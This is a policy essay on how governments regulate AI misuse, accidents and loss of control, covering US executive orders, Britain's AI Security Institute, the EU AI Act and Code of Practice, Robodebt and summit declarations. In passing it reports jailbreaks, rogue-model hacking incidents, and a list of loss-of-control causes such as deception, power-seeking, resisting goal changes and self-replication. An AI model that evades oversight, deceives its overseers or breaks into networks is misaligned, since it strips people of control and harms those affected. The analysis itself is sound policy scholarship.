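Biden's order applied to "dual-use foundation models", broadly trained models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such use. Until the Commerce Department set a better definition, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing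 clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in just under twelve days.

Trump's June order replaced the count of operations with a judgement about one capability. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model's cyber skills make it a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises US legislators, warns that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review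 might be too short to find the risks.

DNA screening is a control applied outside the AI. A model can describe how to build a virus, but an attacker without the right laboratory equipment still has to buy genetic material from a supplier. Biden's order made screening a condition of federal research funding and suggested that a supplier's own statement could serve as proof. The Trump administration wanted to go further. Its plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), called for enforcement instead of "voluntary attestation" and for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.

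Export controls deal with culprits whom US courts cannot reach. The NSCAI wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, partly by restricting exports of the machines that make them. The Action Plan proposed extending those restrictions to the machines' components. But until June 2026, the Trump administration had not restricted the models themselves. In May 2025 its Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing a Biden-era export rule on AI, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation".

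That changed ten days after the June order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a 12 June letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to the AI company Anthropic. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic disabled both. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the company attributed the requirement to reports of "jailbreaks", ways to bypass a model's safety controls, and called the flaws minor and common to other models. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

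The June order addressed users by telling prosecutors to prioritise existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. The March framework would concentrate blame on users further by asking Congress to stop states from penalising developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Carro and Lagnado's experiments suggest why this matters politically. Participants held the user less responsible when the story included a developer.

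### An AI that does what its user wants

Most of these remedies assume that the AI does what its user wants. Giving a powerful model only to trusted partners makes people safer if the model does what those partners intend. Export controls rest on the same assumption, that a model is more dangerous in Beijing than in Boston because different people give it instructions.

A jailbroken model is dangerous because it obeys its user. Developers try to prevent this by training models to refuse some requests no matter who makes them. This safeguard works only if the model reliably follows the developer's rules when they conflict with the user's request. A government that relies on refusals to stop criminals therefore needs the developer to have solved part of the alignment problem, even if the official account of the danger mentions only criminals.

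The assumption is clearest in the June memorandum, which requires AI systems to be "steerable" and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". A system could fully meet that definition while pursuing a badly written objective. The memorandum also requires "controllability", the ability to monitor and correct a system, but contracts must ensure that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on. A supplier that discovered a dangerous fault could not switch the system off itself and would have to persuade the government to act.

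This clause followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes how Anthropic insisted in February that the Defense Department should not use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. Both sides feared misuse, since Anthropic worried about what the government would do with the models and the government worried about who else had control over them.

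The texts do contain exceptions. Biden's definition of a dangerous model included one "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", and companies had to report tests for self-replication. The Action Plan concedes that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposes a research programme on interpretability and control. It presents the lack of explanation mainly as an obstacle to using AI where lives are at stake. The NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* had made a similar argument, warning that leaders will not adopt unpredictable systems and Congress will not fund them. Klare names evidence of rogue behaviour by advanced models among the reasons the administration changed course in 2026, but the June order has no provision that deals with it.

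### Britain renames its institute

The Congressional Research Service reads the June order as continuing a shift from "AI safety", such as aligning models with human values, to "AI security", such as protecting them from cyberattacks. The British government had already made the same change in wording more openly. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would become the AI Security Institute.

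In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute's new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications. The examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve people misusing AI as a tool. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

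Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but the department said the institute would no longer cover bias or freedom of speech. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned that this could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed".

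Research on misalignment continued, and public funding for it became more visible. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* describes it as a £15 million fund to make sure AI systems act as people intend. Grants were up to £1 million per project. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said in Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". The institute later put the fund at over £27 million, with companies and philanthropists among the backers. Applications have since closed, and the institute's staff wrote in its own *The Alignment Project* that they were unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants.

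Officials fitted this work under the new name by broadening the meaning of security. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants to help prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even when the systems attempt them, or to design systems that never make the attempt. The attacker in this description is the AI itself. The renaming therefore removed biased software, a type of accident, from the institute's remit but kept the danger of AI systems attempting harm, which none of the minister's examples covered. The size of the fund shows that this work survived, but not what share of the institute's effort it received compared with misuse.

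### Banned practices and deepfakes

The European Union's AI Act deals with misuse by banning particular practices. As adopted in 2024, Article 5 has eight prohibitions:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm;
- exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty;
- scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment;
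- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions;
- identifying people in public by their faces or other biometric data in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions such as an imminent terrorist threat.

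The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the bans cover selling a system for a prohibited purpose as well as using it. But the practice is usually wrong because of a choice by the deployer, the act's term for a person or organisation that uses AI professionally. When an employer points an emotion-reading camera at staff, for example, the camera may be working as advertised.

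The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation began as a response to deliberate misuse, but it also covers some systemic accidents. It applies to techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and a recital explains that the provider or deployer need not have intended the harm. A company whose chatbot learned to manipulate lonely customers because this increased sales could break Article 5 even if nobody planned the manipulation.

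The act requires professional users to disclose that deepfakes, realistic images or recordings fabricated by AI, are artificial. But deepfakes often come from private individuals, whom the act's definition of a deployer leaves out. Criminal laws cover more people. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 applies even before anything is published, making it an offence to create such an image of an adult or to ask someone else to. These laws don't require a theory of what happens inside a model, because the offence is what a person made or published.

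### Does the language of security bring exceptional measures?

Securitisation is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security matter. In the theory that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, a speaker tells an audience that something they value faces a threat to its existence. If the audience accepts this, the speaker gains permission for measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The theory concerns whether the claim persuades people and leaves open whether the threat is real.

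*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies the theory to 25 American texts by officials, scientists and journalists. It separates a language of threats, with a named enemy and urgent demands, from a language of risks, with diffuse dangers that regulators manage over time. An NSCAI report refers to China 696 times. Militarisation accounted for 10.7 per cent of the coded passages in that report, and regulation for 3.3 per cent. In Biden's order, the shares were 1.6 and 20.3 per cent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells date the NSCAI report to 2019, two years before the final version, so the figures may describe an earlier text. They favour the language of risks because they think it leads to steadier and more cooperative policy.

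The contrast they draw in language is convincing, but the measures do not follow it closely. The NSCAI used the most warlike language, yet most of its recommendations, such as raising non-defence research spending to $32 billion a year, would have needed a vote in Congress. Biden's order used milder language but relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report, and on emergency economic powers for the rules on foreign cloud customers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reply in effect that drug makers and airlines file comparable reports in normal politics. This is true of the duty to report, but Congress had not voted to impose that duty on AI developers.

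The export controls of June 2026 are the best example of an exceptional measure. The government said little about them publicly and published neither the letter imposing them nor its reasons. Just Security's analysis found that officials had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never this broadly. On 26 June, another developer, OpenAI, limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and did not release it broadly until officials approved it in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary framework had become compulsory in practice, without a vote in Congress. The think tank, a critic of Trump, concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate.

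Some versions of the theory allow for securitisation through practice, without a public argument, and these events fit those versions. But they don't help much in predicting rules from official wording, since the wording may come only after the measure. Official wording was also a poor guide in Britain, where ministers adopted the word "security" and gave the institute a new team but no emergency powers. In the AI Act, security mainly loosens the rules, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In these cases, the powers a government already held explain its exceptional measures better than its language does. A US president can invoke emergency and export laws without asking Congress again, whereas an advisory commission can only make recommendations.

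### The case for rules against misuse

Governments have good practical reasons to start with misuse. There is someone to blame, and existing law already provides ways to deal with that person. Police can trace an account, and prosecutors can use a user's requests to show intent. Rules against misuse therefore avoid Stone's objection that complex-system stories identify no culprit.

Officials can also measure what they regulate. A developer can estimate the number of training operations in advance, testers can check whether a model finds and exploits a software flaw, and a DNA supplier can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences. None of the six American texts contains a comparable number for how well a model's aims match its makers'. Measures against misuse can also help other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a state makes attacks elsewhere less likely when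 it limits AI help with biological weapons or protects its companies' models from theft, even if it acts out of self-interest.

Both advantages have limits. The NSCAI most feared hostile governments and terrorists, who are often abroad or hard to identify, and under the March framework a state could not penalise the developer in their place. A count of operations measures how much computation went into a model, which is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. The classified tests that replaced it measure capability more directly, but outsiders cannot check whether officials have set the threshold sensibly.

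Capability tests give some protection against other failures too, since a model that cannot break into a bank cannot do so whoever chooses the target. Criminal penalties give much less protection. The Center for American Progress refers to "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents" in 2026. The main US computer crime law punishes people who knowingly or intentionally gain unauthorised access. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network while carrying out a harmless request, the user may not have intended the break-in, and a prosecutor may have nobody to charge under that law.

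## What do governments regulate when they fear accidents nobody intended?

Product-safety law, unlike computer-crime law, does not depend on intent. Manufacturers must prevent foreseeable harm before they sell a product, even harm that nobody intends. The European Union built most of its AI Act on product-safety law, which suits the systemic-accident story.

### Normal accidents

The best-known theory behind the accident story comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). His main case was Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.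 Staff could have coped with each of these problems separately.

Perrow argued that two properties together make such accidents inevitable in the long run. The first is complex interaction, where parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, where each step triggers the next so fast that nobody has time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to fix a problem in one department before it affects others. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how its parts affect one another. A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

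The theory is discouraging for regulators because an additional safety device adds connections that may cause the next accident. Complexity also requires operators to be free to improvise and tight coupling requires them to follow a drill immediately, and one organisation can hardly do both. Perrow concluded that societies should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied that well-trained organisations run such systems for years with very few accidents. The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow predicted that serious accidents would happen eventually, but not when.

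In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) quotes Perrow's remark that nuclear power systems had not yet had "enough time to express themselves" and suggests that the same may be true of AI. Several AI agents that pass work to one another at machine speed would have both of Perrow's properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling.

### AI as a product

The EU now regulates AI as a product, but the European Commission planned no new law when it published its AI strategy in 2018, according to Smuha (2025) in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. The Commission changed its mind after its expert group pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society organisations demanded binding duties, and some companies asked for legal certainty. It also feared that member states would pass conflicting national rules and divide the single market. It proposed the AI Act in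 April 2021.

Smuha calls the result "product safety legislation at heart". Under EU product law, legislators typically set general requirements, and standards bodies work out the technical details. The law presumes that a manufacturer who follows those standards complies with the requirements. The manufacturer then puts a CE mark on the product, and national authorities can order unsafe products off the market.

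The 2021 proposal applied this method to "high-risk" systems, and the final act keeps it. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs safety checks, such as a toy, a car or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding who receives public benefits. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight.

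Official explanations of these requirements seldom mention a culprit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the act and is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, says in a recital that they address "specific risks inherent to AI systems". Its examples are bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, lack of transparency, and vulnerability to attack. Only the last involves intent to harm. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introduction for the public, explains that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so it may be hard to tell whether an applicant for a job or public benefit was unfairly disadvantaged.

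Perrow and the EU legislators both describe harm that nobody intended. Perrow looked for its causes in the connections between a system's parts, including the people and organisations that run them, while the legislators, working through product law, look mainly at single products with identifiable makers. Focusing on products gives the authorities someone to hold responsible, which Stone thought complex-system explanations could not do, but it makes harm that arises from interactions between products harder to deal with.

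### What each concept expects to go wrong

In the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, most of the material on accidents is in four articles: *Article 3* (definitions), *Article 9* (risk management), *Article 14* (human oversight) and *Article 73* (reporting of serious incidents). A hypothetical product, software that ranks applicants for sales jobs, illustrates the kind of failure each concept is meant to catch.

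**Intended purpose** is the use that the provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve this purpose, so failure in this sense means that a product does not do what its maker promised, as when ranking software puts weak candidates first. The definition is less useful if the promise itself was bad, and risk management under the act has the same weakness.

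**Reasonably foreseeable misuse** means any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A manager who uses the ranking software to choose which staff to dismiss would be misusing it in this sense, perhaps in good faith. The concept mainly addresses improvisation and carelessness, so it has less to do with the tool-misuse story than its name suggests, although it could also cover a predictable crime.

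The definition in the 2021 proposal, as reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I*, mentioned interaction with "other systems". The final act adds "including other AI systems", which would cover applicants' chatbots that learn to write whatever the ranking software rewards. That wording is the closest the definitions come to Perrow's complex interaction.

**Risk management** under Article 9 is repeated for as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates how serious they are, and updates this assessment with what it learns from monitoring the system after sale. It then reduces the risks through design where that is technically feasible, and through controls, information or training where it is not. Before sale, it tests the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. For example,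 the maker of the ranking software might set a limit on how far its error rates for men and women may differ.

The article is written for failures that a careful engineer could have predicted. The accidents Perrow describes are by definition hard to predict, and monitoring catches them only after they have begun. The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If ten employers buy the same software and all ten reject the same people, each rejection may be defensible, but the combined effect is severe. The provider must consider that effect only if changing the product could reasonably reduce it.

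The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The sentence does not specify who makes this judgement, but in practice it is usually the provider, at least until an authority investigates. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for adjusting the main safeguards to the severity and uncertainty of each risk, which would make such judgements easier to check.

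The **human oversight** rules in Article 14 address failures by both the machine and the person supervising it. Supervisors must be able to spot "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", override the output and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt the police and border authorities.

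Three Mile Island shows how much this depends on what supervisors can see. Its operators were trained and alert, but a misleading instrument led them to make matters worse. A recruiter who sees only a ranked list of names has the same problem, since the screen does not show that the software marked down everyone with a career break. A recruiter who knew about automation bias would still not know this. The article therefore also requires that supervisors be able to interpret the output correctly.

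A **serious incident** is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The term covers cases where the other safeguards have failed, even if the system worked as designed. For example, it would apply if the ranking software unlawfully discriminated against women without malfunctioning.

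Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives the provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if it involves critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the causes. This resembles the investigation of an air crash, but aviation safety also depends on reports of near misses. The act defines a serious incident as one that has led to harm, so a dangerous fault that a supervisor caught in time would not count.

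### Which duties apply now

As of December 2026, providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to comply with Article 9 or Article 14. The Omnibus, signed on 8 July, postponed both. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to begin.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff training in AI and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
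| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, and enforcement of the rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for particular uses, such as hiring and public benefits (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

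These dates come from the Omnibus and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Article 73, which requires incident reporting, is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027, so until then the reporting duty covers few systems, if any. The Commission was due to issue guidance on the duty by August 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed only a draft after the Omnibus.

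Many existing systems may remain exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

EU legislators blamed the delay on missing technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, however, Raposo (2026) argues that the act's requirements for high-risk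 systems are too strict, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real", and says that the EU has only given itself more time.

The delay also reflects the kind of failure these rules address. A ban on intimate deepfakes can define the forbidden material and require providers to take reasonable precautions. The Omnibus added such a ban, which applies within five months. A duty to make hiring software accurate enough relies on technical standards that define "enough". The accident rules therefore depend much more on the work of engineers and standards committees than the bans on misuse do.

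### Two meanings of "systemic"

The act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models already apply, but they use the word "systemic" differently from how it is used in finance. In finance, Carey explains, systemic risk is the danger that a whole system breaks down because its parts depend on one another. For example, one bank fails, then its lenders fail, and the damage spreads. The financial meaning is close to Perrow's idea and to the systemic accident.

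Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the models. The definition does not specify what causes the harm, and the examples in Recital 110 include both deliberate misuse and loss of control.

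Either meaning can apply without the other. If a simple credit-scoring program lowers the scores of people who lose their jobs, and a simple hiring program rejects people with low scores, those people could be kept out of work although nobody planned it. This would be a systemic accident, but not a systemic risk under the act, because it involves no advanced model. If a leading model helped a terrorist group design a biological weapon, the act would treat that as a systemic risk, although the attack would be deliberate.

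Carey argues that the legal term "systemic risk" is too vague to guide anyone. The risks of general-purpose AI are still largely speculative, unlike financial crises, which have a documented history. One taxonomy that Carey cites has thirteen main entries and fifty contributing factors. The act also sorts models into only two groups, with and without systemic risk, while the rest of the law uses a graded scale. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

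According to Carey, this vagueness gives power to the providers, because the act leaves them much of the decision about which risks to look for. Another problem is that the systemic-risk duties apply to models, while people are harmed by finished systems built on them. Such a system may escape close oversight if its use is not on the high-risk list. This matters especially for accidents, since many depend on where and how people use a system.

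Carey acknowledges that the term is meant to be flexible, and the act's history supports this aim. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators had to add one after ChatGPT appeared during negotiations. A fixed list of dangers written in 2021 would have been out of date before it became law. The Commission can now adjust the computing threshold without reopening the whole act.

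This is a good argument for letting the Commission revise the thresholds and the list of risks, but a weaker one for leaving the content of the list to the companies, which have an interest in keeping it short. A voluntary Code of Practice now fills part of the gap. Carey does not want general-purpose models to go unregulated, and the criticism would be much weaker if public authorities decided what providers had to look for.

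### Robodebt

The largest scandals over automated government have involved much simpler technology. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the inquiry.

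The scheme compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with what their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax data often covered a whole year. When people did not supply payslips or other details, the system could spread the total evenly over the period. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the second half. Averaging would assign her A$1,000 in every fortnight, even when she earned nothing, so she would seem to have claimed benefits dishonestly. The agency then expected her to prove that she owed nothing, sometimes with payslips several years old.

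The Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The mothers of two young men who killed themselves after learning of alleged debts testified to the Royal Commission.

Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and placed most of the blame on ministers and senior officials. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was unlikely to be lawful without a change in legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not explain this. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not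 prove a debt. The agency did not appeal, and the scheme carried on because the tribunal did not publish such rulings.

The report made 57 recommendations. Holmes asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions, under which agencies would explain in plain language how they use automation, offer a clear way to seek review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. Holmes also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The government accepted nearly all of the recommendations, at least in principle, and began consulting on the framework in November 2024. A 2024 law had already replaced the appeals tribunal and revived the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body on the fairness of government decisions, as Holmes had recommended.

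The AI Act might not have prevented a scheme like Robodebt in Europe. Its high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, but Article 3 defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, and Robodebt used a fixed calculation that officials had chosen. The Dutch tax authority's model for selecting childcare benefit claims to check, which figured in a similar scandal, would probably count as AI because it learned from past cases. The Commission also worries that nobody can find out why a system reached a decision, but that concern hardly applies to Robodebt, because anyone who knew about the averaging could have found the mistake with simple arithmetic.

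### Choices behind an accident

The coding rule would classify Robodebt as a systemic accident if it were described as a computer fault. In Holmes's account, officials ordered the practice that did the harm, so the same rule classifies it as tool misuse, even though they were trying to recover money and did not want to hurt anyone. The facts about the software are the same in both versions, but the classification depends on whether the account includes the people who approved it.

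Official accident stories often leave out the people whose decisions created the risk. When EU legislators describe bias as "inherent to AI systems", they make it sound like a property of the technology. Yet people choose the training data for ranking software, decide how much error to accept, and put it on sale. Carey, following the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, stresses that risks arise from decisions. Perrow made a similar point in political terms, arguing that the underlying issue was power, because a few people can impose risks on many others and keep the benefits.

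Describing a failure as an accident can also reveal the choices that led to it. Early explanations of Three Mile Island focused on the operators' mistakes, but Perrow's account drew attention to the people who had designed the control room and decided to build the plant. Investigators who are not looking for someone to blame may also get franker answers, which is one reason aviation keeps safety reports separate from punishment. Both benefits depend on investigators looking beyond the faulty part to the people who decided to use it.

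The AI Act could put such decisions on record. It requires public authorities to assess how most kinds of high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before using them. Banks and insurers must do the same before using AI to judge creditworthiness or set some insurance prices. An authority planning to use an AI system for a scheme like Robodebt would have to describe in writing whom it might harm and what the authority would do if that happened. The Omnibus postponed this duty and others, so no authority has to write such an assessment before December 2027.

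## How did "loss of control" enter official documents, and what does it mean there?

Impact assessments and incident reports are useful only while people can still change or stop the system. The European Parliament dropped a warning about losing that ability from its 2017 resolution, and governments seldom raised the subject in the years that followed. Britain was an early exception. Its government wrote in the *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and "non-aligned" implies it would not do what people want.

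The strategy defines neither term. It refers to "unforeseeable changes" for the UK and the world but specifies no harm, so the coding rule would leave the sentence uncoded. The strategy's next paragraph covers deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on infrastructure.

The actions attached to this passage gave developers no new duties, including any British laboratory trying to build AGI. The Office for AI, a small government unit, would coordinate an assessment of long-term risks and check how much technical expertise the government had. Officials would also work with the security services and leading researchers on preventing catastrophes. The only legal power in the passage, from the National Security and Investment Act, lets ministers block company takeovers, and the strategy reserved it for "a small number of potentially concerning actors".

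### From Bletchley Park to the AI Act

The vocabulary changed two years later, when the British government hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, governments warned of risks from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration does not mention AGI.

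A separate UK government analysis of scenarios for AI in 2030 suggests a reason for the change. According to the analysis, a model's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it, so a model could be dangerous "without being an AGI". Governments that disagreed about whether AGI was coming could therefore still agree on a sentence about control. China and the United States were among those that agreed, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024.

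The Bletchley Declaration distinguishes intentional misuse from unintended "issues of control", without suggesting that an AI might rebel. The phrase "issues of control" does not specify who loses control or what the AI does. The governments attributed the problem partly to human ignorance, because the models' capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". Under the coding rule, this is a systemic accident. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, gave the wording a B+ and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover.

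"Human intent" is vague too, since a developer, a user and the public may want different things from the same model. In the *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies risks of human extinction, a researcher warned that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined". The governments left those aspects undefined and assigned developers of the most capable models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They also encouraged those developers to disclose how they would limit dangerous capabilities, but the declaration was not binding.

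The phrase was in an EU statute within eight months. *Recital 110*, the European Commission's online copy of that part of the AI Act, contains the same fourteen-word passage, from "potential intentional misuse" to "alignment with human intent". The legislators credited it to "international approaches".

Much of the rest of the recital comes from the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 issued on 30 October 2023. Both list among the dangers, in almost the same words, models that make copies of themselves and events that set off a chain reaction across an entire city. The EU had taken part in the G7 talks and in the Bletchley summit, so its legislators were reusing language that EU negotiators had already accepted.

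The phrase gained some legal weight in the move. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the definition of systemic risk in Article 3 does not mention control. The recital makes it hard for a provider to argue, from the articles alone, that the duty excludes losing control of a model.

### What later summits kept

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers were more specific, describing models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The final statements of the two summits after that contain nothing similar.

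The Paris statement of February 2025, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), mentions neither loss of control nor alignment with human intent. Its signatories, including 58 countries, commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, but the only risks they specifically promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". The United States and Britain did not sign.

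Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its section on trustworthy AI recognises "the importance of security in AI systems" and the value of voluntary, industry-led measures.

The hosts had other priorities. The Paris text is largely about access to AI, jobs and energy use, and the New Delhi text is about spreading AI's benefits to more countries. The summit statements dropped the phrase, but it remained in regulation. In July 2025, five months after Paris, the EU published detailed commitments on loss of control.

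### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes how providers can show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk. The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. One of the chapter's chairs, Marietje Schaake, was a member of the European Parliament in 2016, when she proposed deleting Delvaux's warning about humanity losing control of its creation.

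The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition describes a result, whatever the cause. It would apply if the model resisted its developers or if a stop command failed because of a software fault.

A separate list of possible causes follows: misalignment with human intent or values, deception, power-seeking, resistance to having its goals changed, reasoning about itself, self-replication, self-improvement, and autonomously creating or improving other AI. Power-seeking and resistance to goal changes belong to the creature-rebellion story. Misalignment is broader, because an ordinary training error can make a model depart from what people want.

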